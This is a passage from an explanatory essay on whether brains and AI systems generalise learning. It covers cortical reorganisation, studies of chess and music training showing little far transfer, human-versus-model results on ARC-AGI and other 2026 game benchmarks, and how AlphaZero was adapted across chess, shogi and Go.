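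In many cases, the area keeps its original function and only its source of information changes. One region of visual cortex responds to the sight of bodies, and in blind people it responds to body shapes conveyed by touch or special sounds. The visual word form area also became active when sighted people who had learned braille read with their fingers. Deaf cats show the same pattern. Some are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision, and they lose this advantage when researchers cool an auditory area that normally locates sounds. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive sound signals, does not affect their vision.

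Recovery of language after a stroke around birth also fits this account. Children who recover it use areas in the right half of the brain that mirror the usual language areas on the left. Those areas already take part in language in healthy people, so they have less to learn than, for example, an area for moving the hand would. Most infants who suffer such strokes have lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if healthy tissue could readily take over any lost function.

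The strongest evidence that a brain area can take on a new function comes from people who have been blind since birth. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the visual cortex of these people responded more to meaningful words, complex sentences and harder sums. Those with stronger responses also did better on grammar tests. Listening to the same kinds of language does not activate visual cortex in sighted people, and neither grammar nor arithmetic resembles visual processing. The effect tends to be weaker in people who lost their sight as adults.

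Makin and Krakauer suspect that experiments with such complex tasks have other explanations, and that blindness mostly strengthens weak signals that are present in everyone. Xiao and colleagues reply that stronger signals alone do not seem enough to explain responses that depend on the kind of task and its difficulty, but they accept that no one has conclusively shown a new computation. They also report that much of the visual cortex's internal map survives without any visual experience, even in people born without eyes. Children born with cataracts can see something immediately after surgeons remove the cataracts, in some cases as late as age 12, and they experience some of the usual visual illusions. Their visual cortex had evidently not taken on a different function before the surgery, though the cataracts may have let through a little light.

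Cortex therefore seems to adapt to new sources of information much more easily than it changes what it does with that information. Language in the visual cortex of people born blind may be an exception. So far, researchers have mostly shown that this tissue is active at the same time as a normal language area. To settle the matter, they would need to show that it does the same work.

### A universal learner or a set of modules

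Jacob Cannell argued for a much more flexible brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). In his view, evolution supplies a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and everything else in the mind is learned. He contrasts this with the theory of evolved modules, associated with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. According to that theory, the mind is a collection of inborn programs for particular problems that human ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate or watching for predators, and learning mainly adjusts these programs.

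Cannell's main evidence was the ferrets, blind people who navigate by the echoes of their own clicks, and a device that gives blind people crude sight through patterns on the tongue. He granted that the ferrets' rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex, but thought the rough surgery might be responsible. He also argued that the small size of the genome favours learning, because each extra piece of inborn knowledge takes up space and is harder for evolution to find.

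A reader replied in the comments that specialised regions lie in mostly the same places in different people and even in different species, that damage to them causes specific and often lasting disabilities, and that many newborn mammals can already perform complex behaviours. The shared layout is weaker evidence than it looks, because a universal learner might also develop the same layout in everyone. Fibres from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places in every brain, and people have many experiences in common. Lasting disabilities are also compatible with learning, because an adult may have too little spare tissue or time to relearn a lost skill. Behaviour at birth is harder for Cannell to explain. His small library of simple circuits could account for walking, but not easily for the burrows of deer mice, which vary between species regardless of upbringing.

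The two theories also overlap. Cannell allows some inborn circuits, and Zador expects inborn wiring to speed up learning rather than replace it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a compromise proposed by Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with little knowledge, and a mostly inborn steering subsystem, which sets goals and rewards. Instead of building in a finished face recogniser, evolution could then make faces interesting to children, so that nearly all of them learn to recognise faces. That fits the early preference for faces in babies and monkeys, but that preference does not by itself explain how newborns can already tell one face from another.

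In *A Decade Later* (2025), Cannell's company counted the progress of AI since 2015 as evidence for his view. That progress shows that a simple learning method can produce complex skills if it has enough data, but it cannot show that brains acquire their skills this way, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to supply some of them in advance. Researchers also disagree about how much inborn architecture matters. Wack (2026) proposes that the brains of rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) differ not only in size but also in how they generate and pass on the signals that guide learning. If he is right, enlarging a mouse brain would not enable it to learn what a human brain can.

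### Fitting the world without finding its rules

Both theories leave open what kind of knowledge a brain acquires. It might discover general rules, or it might collect so many examples that it rarely needs rules. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and artificial networks mostly do the second, which they call direct fit. In their view, both adjust vast numbers of connections until their behaviour suits their surroundings, without working out the causes behind what they observe. The brain has enough connections for this. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or about 300 million connections.

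Hasson and colleagues distinguish between interpolation, which fills in the gaps between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. For example, a learner might know the values of y = x² only at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and join these points with straight lines. For x = 1.5 it predicts 2.5, close to the correct answer of 2.25. For x = 6 it extends the last line and predicts 24, although the correct answer is 36. With an example at every tenth between 0 and 3, its errors within that range shrink to at most 0.0025, but it still predicts 26.7 for x = 6. Adding examples within the range does not fix the extrapolation, whereas a learner that found the rule would be right for every x.

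Statistics textbooks treat this as a reason to look for simple rules. Hasson and colleagues reply that a learner can widen the range of its examples until they cover most of what it meets in life. Their main illustration is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people and was 95% to 99% accurate on common tests. It also worked on people who were not in its training data, because almost any new face lies somewhere between faces that were. Hasson and colleagues expect that if its developers had left out East Asian faces, it would have had trouble telling them apart, as many people do with faces from groups they seldom meet. They also argue that people are good at recognising the roughly 5,000 faces they know, rather than faces in general, and predict that a network trained on 5,000 people would perform more like a human.

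Under direct fit, brains and networks look alike in that both are general within the range of their experience and unreliable outside it. Direct fit also explains why a brain might predict the path of a ball very well without any knowledge of Newton's laws, much as the orbit model did with its planets.

But some human knowledge extends beyond the examples it was learned from. A child who has learned to add on paper can add two 30-digit numbers without having seen a sum of that length, because the same steps apply to each column. Hasson and colleagues accept that existing direct-fit models fell short on some high-level tasks. Their account is most convincing for perception and practised skills, where people have many examples and usually cannot state the rule they are following.

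### What chess masters remember

Chess is a practised skill of this kind. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested the memory of a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from a real game, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

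The master therefore did not have an exceptional memory in general. A real position contains familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind a row of pawns, and the master could remember each group as one item. Psychologists call these groups chunks. Later studies with more players found that experts keep a small advantage even on scrambled boards, probably because some familiar groups occur there by chance. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) estimates that a chess expert has memorised tens of thousands of chunks.

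Such knowledge is of little use elsewhere, because problems in other fields, such as algebra, do not contain arrangements of pawns. Even within a profession or a game, knowledge carries over only partly, for example between cardiology and neurology, or between chess players who specialise in different openings. This supports the 1901 theory of the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements. On their theory, near transfer between similar tasks should be common and far transfer rare. The volunteers in the plant-location experiment by Holton and colleagues could reuse what they had learned because the two tasks had similar rules.

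### Whether chess and music lessons improve other skills

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread.) Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. Many schools and parents have concluded that chess makes children cleverer, but clever children may simply be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give lessons to some children and not to others, and compare them afterwards:

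effect size = (average score with lessons − average score without) / standard deviation

Sala and Gobet combined the results of many such experiments. Across 24 chess studies with more than 5,000 children, the average effect of lessons was 0.34 overall and 0.38 for mathematics. An effect of 0.38 means a typical child who had chess lessons would outscore about 65% of the children who had none, compared with 50% if the lessons did nothing. *Your move*, another study of chess and mathematics, cites the same analysis as a sign that chess skills transfer to school subjects.

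The comparison groups make that reading doubtful. Nearly all the chess studies used a passive control group, whose children continued their normal lessons. Children who start chess also get a new activity, an enthusiastic instructor and teachers who expect them to improve. An active control group gets these too, through lessons in something else. Suppose the excitement of a new activity raises scores by 0.30 and chess itself adds 0.05. The measured effect of chess would then be 0.35 compared with a passive group, but only 0.05 compared with children who learned another game.

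Music studies show how much the choice of comparison group matters, because many of them used active groups. Music lessons had an average effect of 0.25 on children's cognitive and academic skills compared with passive groups, but only 0.03 compared with active groups, with a margin of error that included zero. Exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, had an effect of 0.18 on other skills compared with passive groups and 0.05 compared with active ones. The exercises did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 even compared with active groups. Only one chess study had an active group, and its effect was 0.10.

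Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later reported a reanalysis that applied one method to all these kinds of training and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones. The figures below are for far transfer in typically developing children.

| Training | Effect before corrections, all control groups | Samples | Corrected effect, active control groups only | Samples |
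|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.13 | 9 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Music | 0.19 | 36 | −0.02 | 17 |
| Working memory | 0.13 | 25 | 0.01 | 15 |

Results for adults and for video games were similar. Effects varied between studies no more than chance would produce if the true effect were zero everywhere. Gobet and Sala conclude flatly from this that far transfer does not exist. That conclusion is reasonable for working memory training, which many researchers have tested, but three samples are too few to be so sure about chess.

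*Cognitive enrichment through art*, a report on a trial of music and visual arts for children, criticises Sala and Gobet's results on music for combining very different kinds of lesson. It cites a later analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues, which considered only children who learned to play an instrument and found an effect of 0.26. The children improved in literacy, short-term memory and a few other skills, but not in mathematics or general intelligence. However, *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* reports effects around zero in the best-designed studies, which used active control groups and assigned children at random.

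### Chess lessons in English schools

The largest trial of chess lessons took place in England. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* describes the trial, which involved 100 schools and 4,009 Year 5 pupils, aged nine or ten. In the 2013/14 school year, experienced chess players offered 30 hours of lessons, usually in place of subjects such as music or physical education. The pupils took national tests a year after the lessons ended. *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that chess had affected the pupils' scores in mathematics, reading or science.

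The trial had only a passive control group, but this does not weaken its finding of no benefit, because excitement about chess should have raised the chess pupils' scores, not hidden a real improvement. Two other weaknesses matter more. The tests came so late that a short-lived benefit could have faded, and they may have been too easy to show improvement among the best pupils.

Smaller experiments in Italy avoided the delay and included comparison groups that learned a different game. In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), Sala and Gobet compared 233 pupils who learned chess, learned checkers or had only their normal lessons. After 25 hours of instruction, the pupils took a test of six mathematical problems. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. Differences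 of this size could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 52 pupils, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some lessons in mathematics and science. The averages were 2.30 for chess, 1.63 for Go and 2.60 for pupils who kept their normal lessons.

Neither experiment could have detected a small benefit. The test was short and difficult, the researchers did not assign classes at random in the first experiment, and the second had only one class for each activity. But if chess improved mathematics by as much as 0.38, the English trial should probably have found some benefit, so the safest way for a school to improve its mathematics results is to teach mathematics.

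### Many skills, but little far transfer

People can learn many things they did not evolve to do, including reading, braille, chess and algebra. Their brain regions have fairly stable functions, so learning a wide range of skills does not require uniform, all-purpose tissue. The experiments count against the idea that practising one demanding skill strengthens a general ability that then improves other skills.

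People still draw on earlier skills when they learn a new one. The children in these trials could already talk, count and take turns, and they used all of this to learn chess. A trial of 15 to 30 hours tests only whether learning chess improves mathematics, and it seems to do so very little. Such a short trial cannot measure what years of childhood and schooling contribute to learning a new skill.

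Marcus wanted a general machine to carry over what it learned from one game to the next. People do this between related tasks, but seldom between distant ones. Someone who is good at chess, cooking and accounting has usually had to practise all three.

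## People and machines compared on unfamiliar tasks

If people have to practise each new skill, their advantage over machines may be that they need less practice. Researchers test this by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar task and measuring how quickly each learns it. For years people won most of these comparisons easily, but in 2026 the best language models caught up with them on several.

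### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, taking into account what the learner already knew and how much experience it needed. His full formula averages over many tasks. For a single task, and for learners that reach the same level of skill, it comes down to roughly

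efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

- Difficulty of generalising is how far the test differs from what the learner met in practice.
- Prior knowledge is everything useful that the learner brings to the task, whether from evolution, earlier training or a programmer.
- Experience is the information it takes in while learning the task.

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge. One practises on ten million levels of a maze game and the other on a hundred, and both can then solve 95% of new levels. They are equally skilled, but the second program is far more efficient because it needed less experience and the new levels resembled its practice levels less closely.

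A high score on a practised task hides this difference, because developers can produce skill by training a system on more data or by writing the skill into a program. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on new puzzles and games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a program scores 100% on a set of published games by replaying moves recorded from people, but has learned nothing and would be useless at any other game.

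Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on its success across many environments, regardless of how it became able to succeed, whereas Chollet's also accounts for how much prior knowledge and experience the agent needed. Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge systems by how fast they learn, but they think he contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

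The formula is hard to apply because nobody can measure everything useful that an adult has gained from evolution and twenty years of life, or that a language model has gained from its training text. Tests based on Chollet's idea therefore use tasks that should be new to everyone, and count only the experience gained during the test.

### How much of human speed is prior knowledge

In early comparisons on video games, people far outperformed neural networks. After 924 hours of practice at Frostbite, the DQN still played far worse than a person who had practised for two. The networks' skills also transferred poorly to altered versions of a game. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues trained a standard game-playing agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then made small changes to the game, such as raising the paddle slightly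 or adding a wall. The agent played the altered versions badly, whereas a person would adjust almost at once.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) studied how prior knowledge helps people play an unfamiliar game. They built a simple game with ladders, spikes and a key, and people finished it in about two minutes. They then changed the graphics but not the rules, so that players could no longer tell by sight what was an object, what was dangerous or what they could climb. People needed more than 20 minutes to finish some of these versions. General expectations, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike, helped players most.

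So prior knowledge made people about ten times faster in that game. A network that starts with random weights has none, which explains part of its slowness, though 20 minutes is still far less than hundreds of hours. Better learning methods also narrowed the gap. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues gave a program two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. The program learned to predict what would happen in each game and used the predictions to plan. Its median score was 109% of the human one, though it still learned each game separately.

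### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test alongside his definition. Its puzzles use pairs of coloured grids, like those of ConceptARC. Here is a small invented one, with letters for colours and dots for black squares:

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R . . R . | R R R R . | . G . . G | . G G G G | Y . . Y . | Y Y Y Y . |
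| . . . . . | . . . . . | Y . . R . | Y . . R . | G . . . B | G . . . B |
| . B . B . | . B B B . | . . . . . | . . . . . | . R . . R | . R R R R |

The first example is consistent with filling the space between any two coloured squares in a row. In the second example, the space between yellow and red stays black, so the rule must be to join squares of the same colour. Someone who has never seen the puzzle can work this out from the two examples. Practice at other puzzles helps only a little if each has its own rule.

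Machines did poorly on the test for years. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights during the test. Models that reason in steps then overtook these specialised programs, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, OpenAI's leading model in November 2026, at 98.5%.

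The second test, from March 2025, has the same format as the first but needs more steps of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds on the first test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 3%. One forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, took this as evidence against human-level AI in the very near future and recommended the test as the best available measure of progress. By December 2025 the top commercial model solved 37.6%, at a cost that ARC Prize reported as $2.20 per puzzle. In November 2026 the Astra version of GPT-6.2 solved 95.8%.

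Not everyone finds the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 97% and 98% for the two people who tried the private puzzles of the first test. But according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, an independent study of 1,729 crowd-workers found averages of 76% on one public set and 64% on another. For the second test, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so each puzzle can be solved by some people, but one person may not be able to solve them all.

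It is less clear how efficiently the models learned. ARC Prize suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained them on large numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the test's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt did not mention the code. A model that has practised on a million generated puzzles may solve new ones without being an efficient learner in Chollet's sense. High scores also don't show that models use the intended rules, and o3 often did not use them.

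### Games without instructions

The third test, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out how the game works and how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, but allowed basic ideas such as objects, gravity and things that act with a purpose. These ideas are close to the expectations that helped Dubey's players most, so people still start with useful knowledge.

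ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes with the median for people who finished the same level:

level score = (median human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Later levels count for more. Suppose that a game has five levels and people need 20 actions for each. A model takes 20, 25 and 40 actions on the first three and fails the fourth, which ends its game. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is

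(1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 0 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 20.2%

This harsh scoring does not explain the poor results in March, when the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A model that finished only the first two levels of every such game, at the slowest pace this limit allows, would still have scored 0.8%.

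The claim that people can solve every game also needs qualification, because ARC Prize kept games that at least two of about ten members of the public finished. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, where players finished a total of 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished another. Most attempts lasted less than ten minutes, and some players might have succeeded with more time. *momom2's Shortform* fairly criticises the baseline for ignoring everyone who failed and the formula for punishing any model slower than a successful person. A typical member of the public would score well below 100%.

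Models improved very quickly over the following months:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

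The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the November figures for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup. ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2, probably from an adapted setup.

### What a test setup supplies

A language model needs other software, often called a harness, to play a game. The harness describes the screen to the model, passes on its moves and controls what information carries over to the next turn. The harness may also supply advice or tools, such as one for running code.

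In ARC Prize's standard setup, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools, and keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward between turns. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer offers to all its customers. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

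ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup, even with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% at the highest setting on the standard setup. (ARC Prize ran each combination once, so small differences mean little.) The weights were the same in both setups, so much of the model's ability to adapt to a game depended on access to its own earlier work. But memory was not enough without good weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory features.

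During a game, the model's weights stay fixed and it learns by writing notes. Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. In one note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gave the player's position, load and direction.

Some harnesses contain much more human help. A team at Duke University designed one using three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. Most of the adaptability came from the designers. Chollet accepts general memory settings as fair but rejects harnesses made for the test. Lake and colleagues objected similarly to AlphaGo, which needed its engineers to adapt it to each variant of Go. That objection does not apply to the Provider Adapter, since nobody changes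 it from game to game, and people also remember their earlier thoughts while they play.

### Actions, cost and practice

The best models now learn these games in fewer actions than people do. With the adapted setup and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could finish the games. But actions are only part of a player's effort, and a model can reason at length between moves without losing points.

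Models are also more expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. If people finish 42% of games, each finished game costs about $35, a tenth of the model's cost. The comparison is rough because it combines two sets of games, and because wages pay for a person's time while computing charges pay for machines and energy. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

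The amount of practice behind a score is the hardest thing to compare. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the third test had become public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a separate set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement on those, and Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game proves little and that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Both accounts may be right, because training on similar games can teach a model general skill in exploring and testing ideas while also adding to the experience by which Chollet would divide its score.

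ARC Prize's paper says that models' reasoning seems tied to what they already know, while people's reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field. Dubey's study gives reason to doubt that contrast, because its players became ten times slower when the game's objects looked unfamiliar.

### Other newly made games

If a model did well on the ARC-AGI games only because its developers had prepared for them, it should do much worse on other new games. Several groups made such games in 2026, with mixed results.

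The earliest results came from *AI GameStore* (2026), which tested seven models in February on 100 games based on popular phone and computer games. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. These games were visual, and later tests mostly used text so that difficulty interpreting images would not be mistaken for poor reasoning.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games that usually take place on a single line of characters. In one, the player learns that using the letter n builds a bridge across a barrier. On the next level, the barrier is three characters wide and the bridge is too short. The player can experiment in a practice area, discover that standing on a ~ triples the effect, then carry the ~ to the barrier and cross. Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. For each game, at least one person won at the first attempt, but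 many players were puzzle enthusiasts, and some played for more than an hour.

When Battleday and colleagues also gave the rules to an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules itself. So it could follow unfamiliar rules well but often failed to discover them. More elaborate harnesses did not help on the hardest games. The basic setup already preserved a model's reasoning where possible, which may have left less room for scores to improve than in ARC Prize's standard setup.

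In the Witness games, the player draws a path across a grid and has to work out which paths the hidden rules allow. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 24% of the levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved 23%. These figures understate what the models could do, because a run ended at the first level a model failed and the later levels counted as unsolved. Still, Fable 5 solved fewer than five levels per game on average, and most models solved fewer than three. On a separate set of games, knowing the rules raised Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8 on a scale similar to ARC Prize's. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it had trouble using the rules as well as finding them.

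Astra scored almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI games but did worse on Witness. Preparation for ARC-AGI might explain some of the difference, but the tests also differ in other ways. Witness used its own setup, which supplied notes and a record of recent attempts but no tools, and its later levels are larger and harder.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Models and college students played each game five or ten times, which gives a fuller picture of learning than a single attempt. Between 21 and 30 students tried each game, and the table shows results for the most successful students, not typical ones.

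| Player | Best score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Five best students on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's own harness | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, in a general harness | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in a general harness | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, in a general harness | 76.2 | 56.1 |

The best students achieved the best individual results, but the best models did better on average. Li and colleagues found that the top three students varied their strategies more than the models did. After a bad attempt, these students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. Models tended to repeat whatever had partly worked. One harness made this worse by turning experience into written rules. After one combination of ingredients failed, the rules excluded many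 others, including one that would have succeeded.

Weaker models also sometimes relied on a shortcut, choosing the same menu position each time even though the characters and menus changed between attempts and the rules did not. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the characters and menus stayed the same and by 2.2 when they changed. Opus 5's improvement fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per attempt.

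### Learning that lasts after the session

All these games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. They also mostly test learning within one session. A model's discoveries about a game are stored only in its notes and the record of play. The setup for Witness, for example, erases the notes before the next game. Unless someone saves the discoveries or trains the model on them, it starts each game with the same weights and no record of what it found earlier.

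People can remember a game the next day without anyone arranging for them to, but the tests do not measure this advantage. ARC Prize let each person play each game only once, so its results cannot show how much players retained or whether earlier games helped with later ones.

Some developers have tried to make networks retain what they learn. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent from May 2026 whose weights kept changing as it moved from game to game. It scored 63.1% on the public games, which its developer could study in advance. Ning and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of their games and then tested it on games with different rules. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four other tests of discovery. This lasting transfer to new tasks was modest, and the same training did not improve a smaller model.

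## Systems built for chess and what had to change between games

The language models in those tests played new games with the same weights and architecture. But the claim that a new task such as chess needs a new architecture was about narrower systems. It is fairer to test that claim by looking at what engineers had to change when they adapted a program built for one game to play another. DeepMind adapted its Go program to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2017.

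### Elo ratings

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict how well each should score against another. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 2200 who meets one rated 2000 should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76 points per game on average. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so it would stay the same if everyone in a group gained 500 points. That makes ratings from separate groups of players hard to compare.

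### Chess knowledge written by hand

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It used chess knowledge that programmers had written by hand, not a neural network, and ran partly on 480 chips designed for chess.

Programs of this kind have two main parts. An evaluation function scores a position by adding up features such as extra pieces, freedom of movement and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a number that people have chosen or tuned. A search then examines possible continuations, assuming that each side plays its best move, and skips lines that cannot affect the decision. Suppose one move guarantees at least an even position. If the opponent could answer a second move by winning a rook, the search can reject that move without examining other replies. Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, added many more rules specific to chess, a book of openings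 and tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

Little of this is useful in Go, which has no kings or rooks. Programs with hand-written knowledge therefore had to be redesigned for a new game, and even the search had to change. Plaat recounts that generations of researchers had relied on this kind of look-ahead, but that a method from 2006, which samples some continuations and deliberately skips others, worked much better in Go.

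### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero replaced the hand-written knowledge with a neural network, which receives a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

AlphaZero uses the network's move probabilities and position evaluations to guide a search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability, a good average value so far and few previous visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. The moves that the search visits most often are usually better than those the network initially rated most probable, so they can serve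 as training examples for the network.

Suppose that the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and predicts a result of 0.1. The search visits these moves 200, 520 and 80 times, or 25%, 65% and 10% of the time, and the player eventually wins. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, πₐ is the share of visits to move a, and the last term is a small penalty on large weights θ. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the second is 1.12. If the network had predicted a win and the search's own percentages, they would be 0 and 0.86. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search in turn provides better examples. Since AlphaZero learns only by self-play, it needs no human games.

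In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It trained this quickly because 5,000 specialised processors were generating games, 44 million of them by the end. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 points corresponds to an Elo gap of about 100. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the exact margin means little, but AlphaZero clearly played at a superhuman level. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

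### What changed between chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero's design came from AlphaGo Zero, a program for Go. Silver and colleagues used the same learning method, the same network architecture and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. They adjusted the amount of random noise that made the program try unusual moves, because the games differ in how many moves are legal, and they set different limits on game length. They also dropped some features that suited only Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which would not work in chess because pawns only move forward.

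| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the input | 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 | 9 × 9 × 362 = 29,322 | 19 × 19 × 17 = 6,137 |
| Possible moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Starting weights | random | random | random |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent in a 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) |
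| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Most of the changes were in how the network's input and output were encoded. Go needs only 17 input grids, two for the stones in each of the last eight positions and one for whose turn it is. Its output has one entry for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. In chess, the output has 73 entries for each square a piece could move from: 56 for moves in a straight line (eight directions and up to seven squares), eight for knight moves and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. These differences change the size of the network's first and last layers, but not the design of the layers between them. When the researchers replaced the grids of moves with a plain list, the results were almost identical, though training was slightly slower.

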